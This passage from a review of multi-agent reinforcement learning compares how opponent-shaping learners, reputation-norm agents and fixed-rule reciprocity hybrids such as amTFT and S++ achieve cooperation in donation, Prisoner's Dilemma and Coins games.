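One test used two partners that follow a norm called Stern Judging. Under this norm, a donor earns a good rating by giving to players with good reputations and refusing those with bad ones. Full cooperation would bring an average of (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5 points per interaction, because a player gains 10 points as the recipient half the time and loses 1 as the donor the other half.

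With access to its partners' true policies, the agent averaged about 3.25 points and learned to treat partners according to their reputations in all five runs. When it had to learn models of its partners, it did so in seven of ten runs, with an average of 3.06 points. In the other three runs it treated all partners alike and earned about 2.22. Even the successful runs needed 100 episodes of random play first, so that the models would cover behaviour outside the partners' usual routine.

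In a harder test, the agent had to learn both giving and rating. One partner gave more as its own reputation and the recipient's improved, and the other never gave anything. The agent earned 99% of the reference score of 2.25, while three standard learning methods earned 69% to 80% and learned to treat everyone the same. When each pair of players could meet only once in each role, the agent's score fell to 79% and it no longer rated donors differently.

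Like tit-for-tat, the learned policy is conditional: it helps players with good reputations and refuses those with bad ones. The partners already rewarded this behaviour, so these tests show that an agent can learn a norm that others enforce, but not that a group of selfish learners would create one. In a Prisoner's Dilemma version, Lin and colleagues found that the agent broke the norm by exploiting partners with good reputations to earn the temptation payoff.

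### Cooperation among ordinary learners

Ordinary deep Q-networks sometimes learn to cooperate without any of these methods. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) placed 32 such learners in networks where each played only its neighbours and saw its current opponent's last move. In densely connected networks, more than 80% of interactions often ended in mutual defection. In sparse networks with long paths between agents, that share usually stayed below 60%.

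Letting agents choose their partners also increased cooperation, but showing them their partner's identity could undo the benefit. With one past move visible, adding identity reduced mutual cooperation to less than 30% of interactions. Defectors could choose unconditional cooperators and avoid agents that retaliated. With five or ten past moves visible, cooperation rose above 50% again.

However, cooperation alone doesn't prove that agents have learned reciprocity. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* that moderate random exploration could lead agents to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma where defection damages a shared environment. The agents saw only the state of that environment, so they couldn't respond directly to a partner's last move.

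### The missing comparison with hybrid agents

No published study appears to have played a learned shaper against a fixed-rule hybrid in the same Markov game. Crandall and colleagues' tournament included tit-for-tat, but its matrix games did not require learned policies. Peysakhovich and Lerer compared amTFT with CCC, which also has a fixed rule. Stastny and colleagues used both amTFT and LOLA, but they studied how separately trained agents coordinate, not which method works better.

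The two groups' Coins scores can't be compared directly because they come from different versions of the game. Two perfect cooperators earn about 68 points each in Lerer and Peysakhovich's version and about 25 each in Eccles and colleagues' version.

Rescaling the scores would not remove all the differences. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), a new coin of the same colour replaces each collected coin at the next step, and if both players reach a coin together, both collect it. A theft therefore reduces the victim's later supply less than it would in a version where coins are scarce. This changes how much a theft harms the victim and how much a player loses by retaliating.

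The experiments also measure different things. Lerer and Peysakhovich's main scores come from games, averaging 500 steps, between policies that had finished training. A shaper's score can cover many episodes in which its partner is still learning, including early ones where shaping has had little effect. A fair test would give both agents the same game, partners and information.

### Cost, unfamiliar partners and explanation

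Learning-aware methods usually need more training than a hybrid because they must simulate partners that are also learning. Lee and colleagues point out that shapers such as COALA-PG also need retraining for each game. A hybrid needs new policies for each game too, but its designer can train them by ordinary self-play and keep the same switching rule. Some learned methods are still fast in small games. Lin and colleagues ran all their experiments in about eight hours on one laptop processor, and S++ often learns to cooperate within relatively few rounds.

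S++ also has the best evidence of success with unfamiliar partners, because its designers tested it with 24 other algorithms and with people. The evidence for COALA-PG comes mostly from the kinds of partner it trained with, though it also got agents trained with the M-FOS rule to cooperate. The reciprocity gradient depends on accurate models of its partners. In the test with Stern Judging, its simulated games overestimated its payoff by about 1 point per interaction.

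A fixed rule has an advantage against a partner that tries to shape its behaviour, because the rule cannot learn to accept less. If the stingy agent from the donation game met plain tit-for-tat, each unreturned favour would reduce later cooperation on both sides, and the chance of cooperation would halve about every six rounds until both always defected. The stingy agent would have to return every favour to keep the benefits of cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues found that learning-aware agents gave up extortion when they trained with partners they could not quickly shape, and an agent with a fixed reciprocity rule should be such a partner.

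The rule is also easier to explain. With amTFT, a designer can identify the debit that triggered a retaliation and calculate how long the retaliation will last. COALA-PG's response comes from a recurrent network, with no separate threshold or account to inspect. S++ loses less of this clarity than the shaping methods do, because each of its experts follows a plan that S# can express in words.
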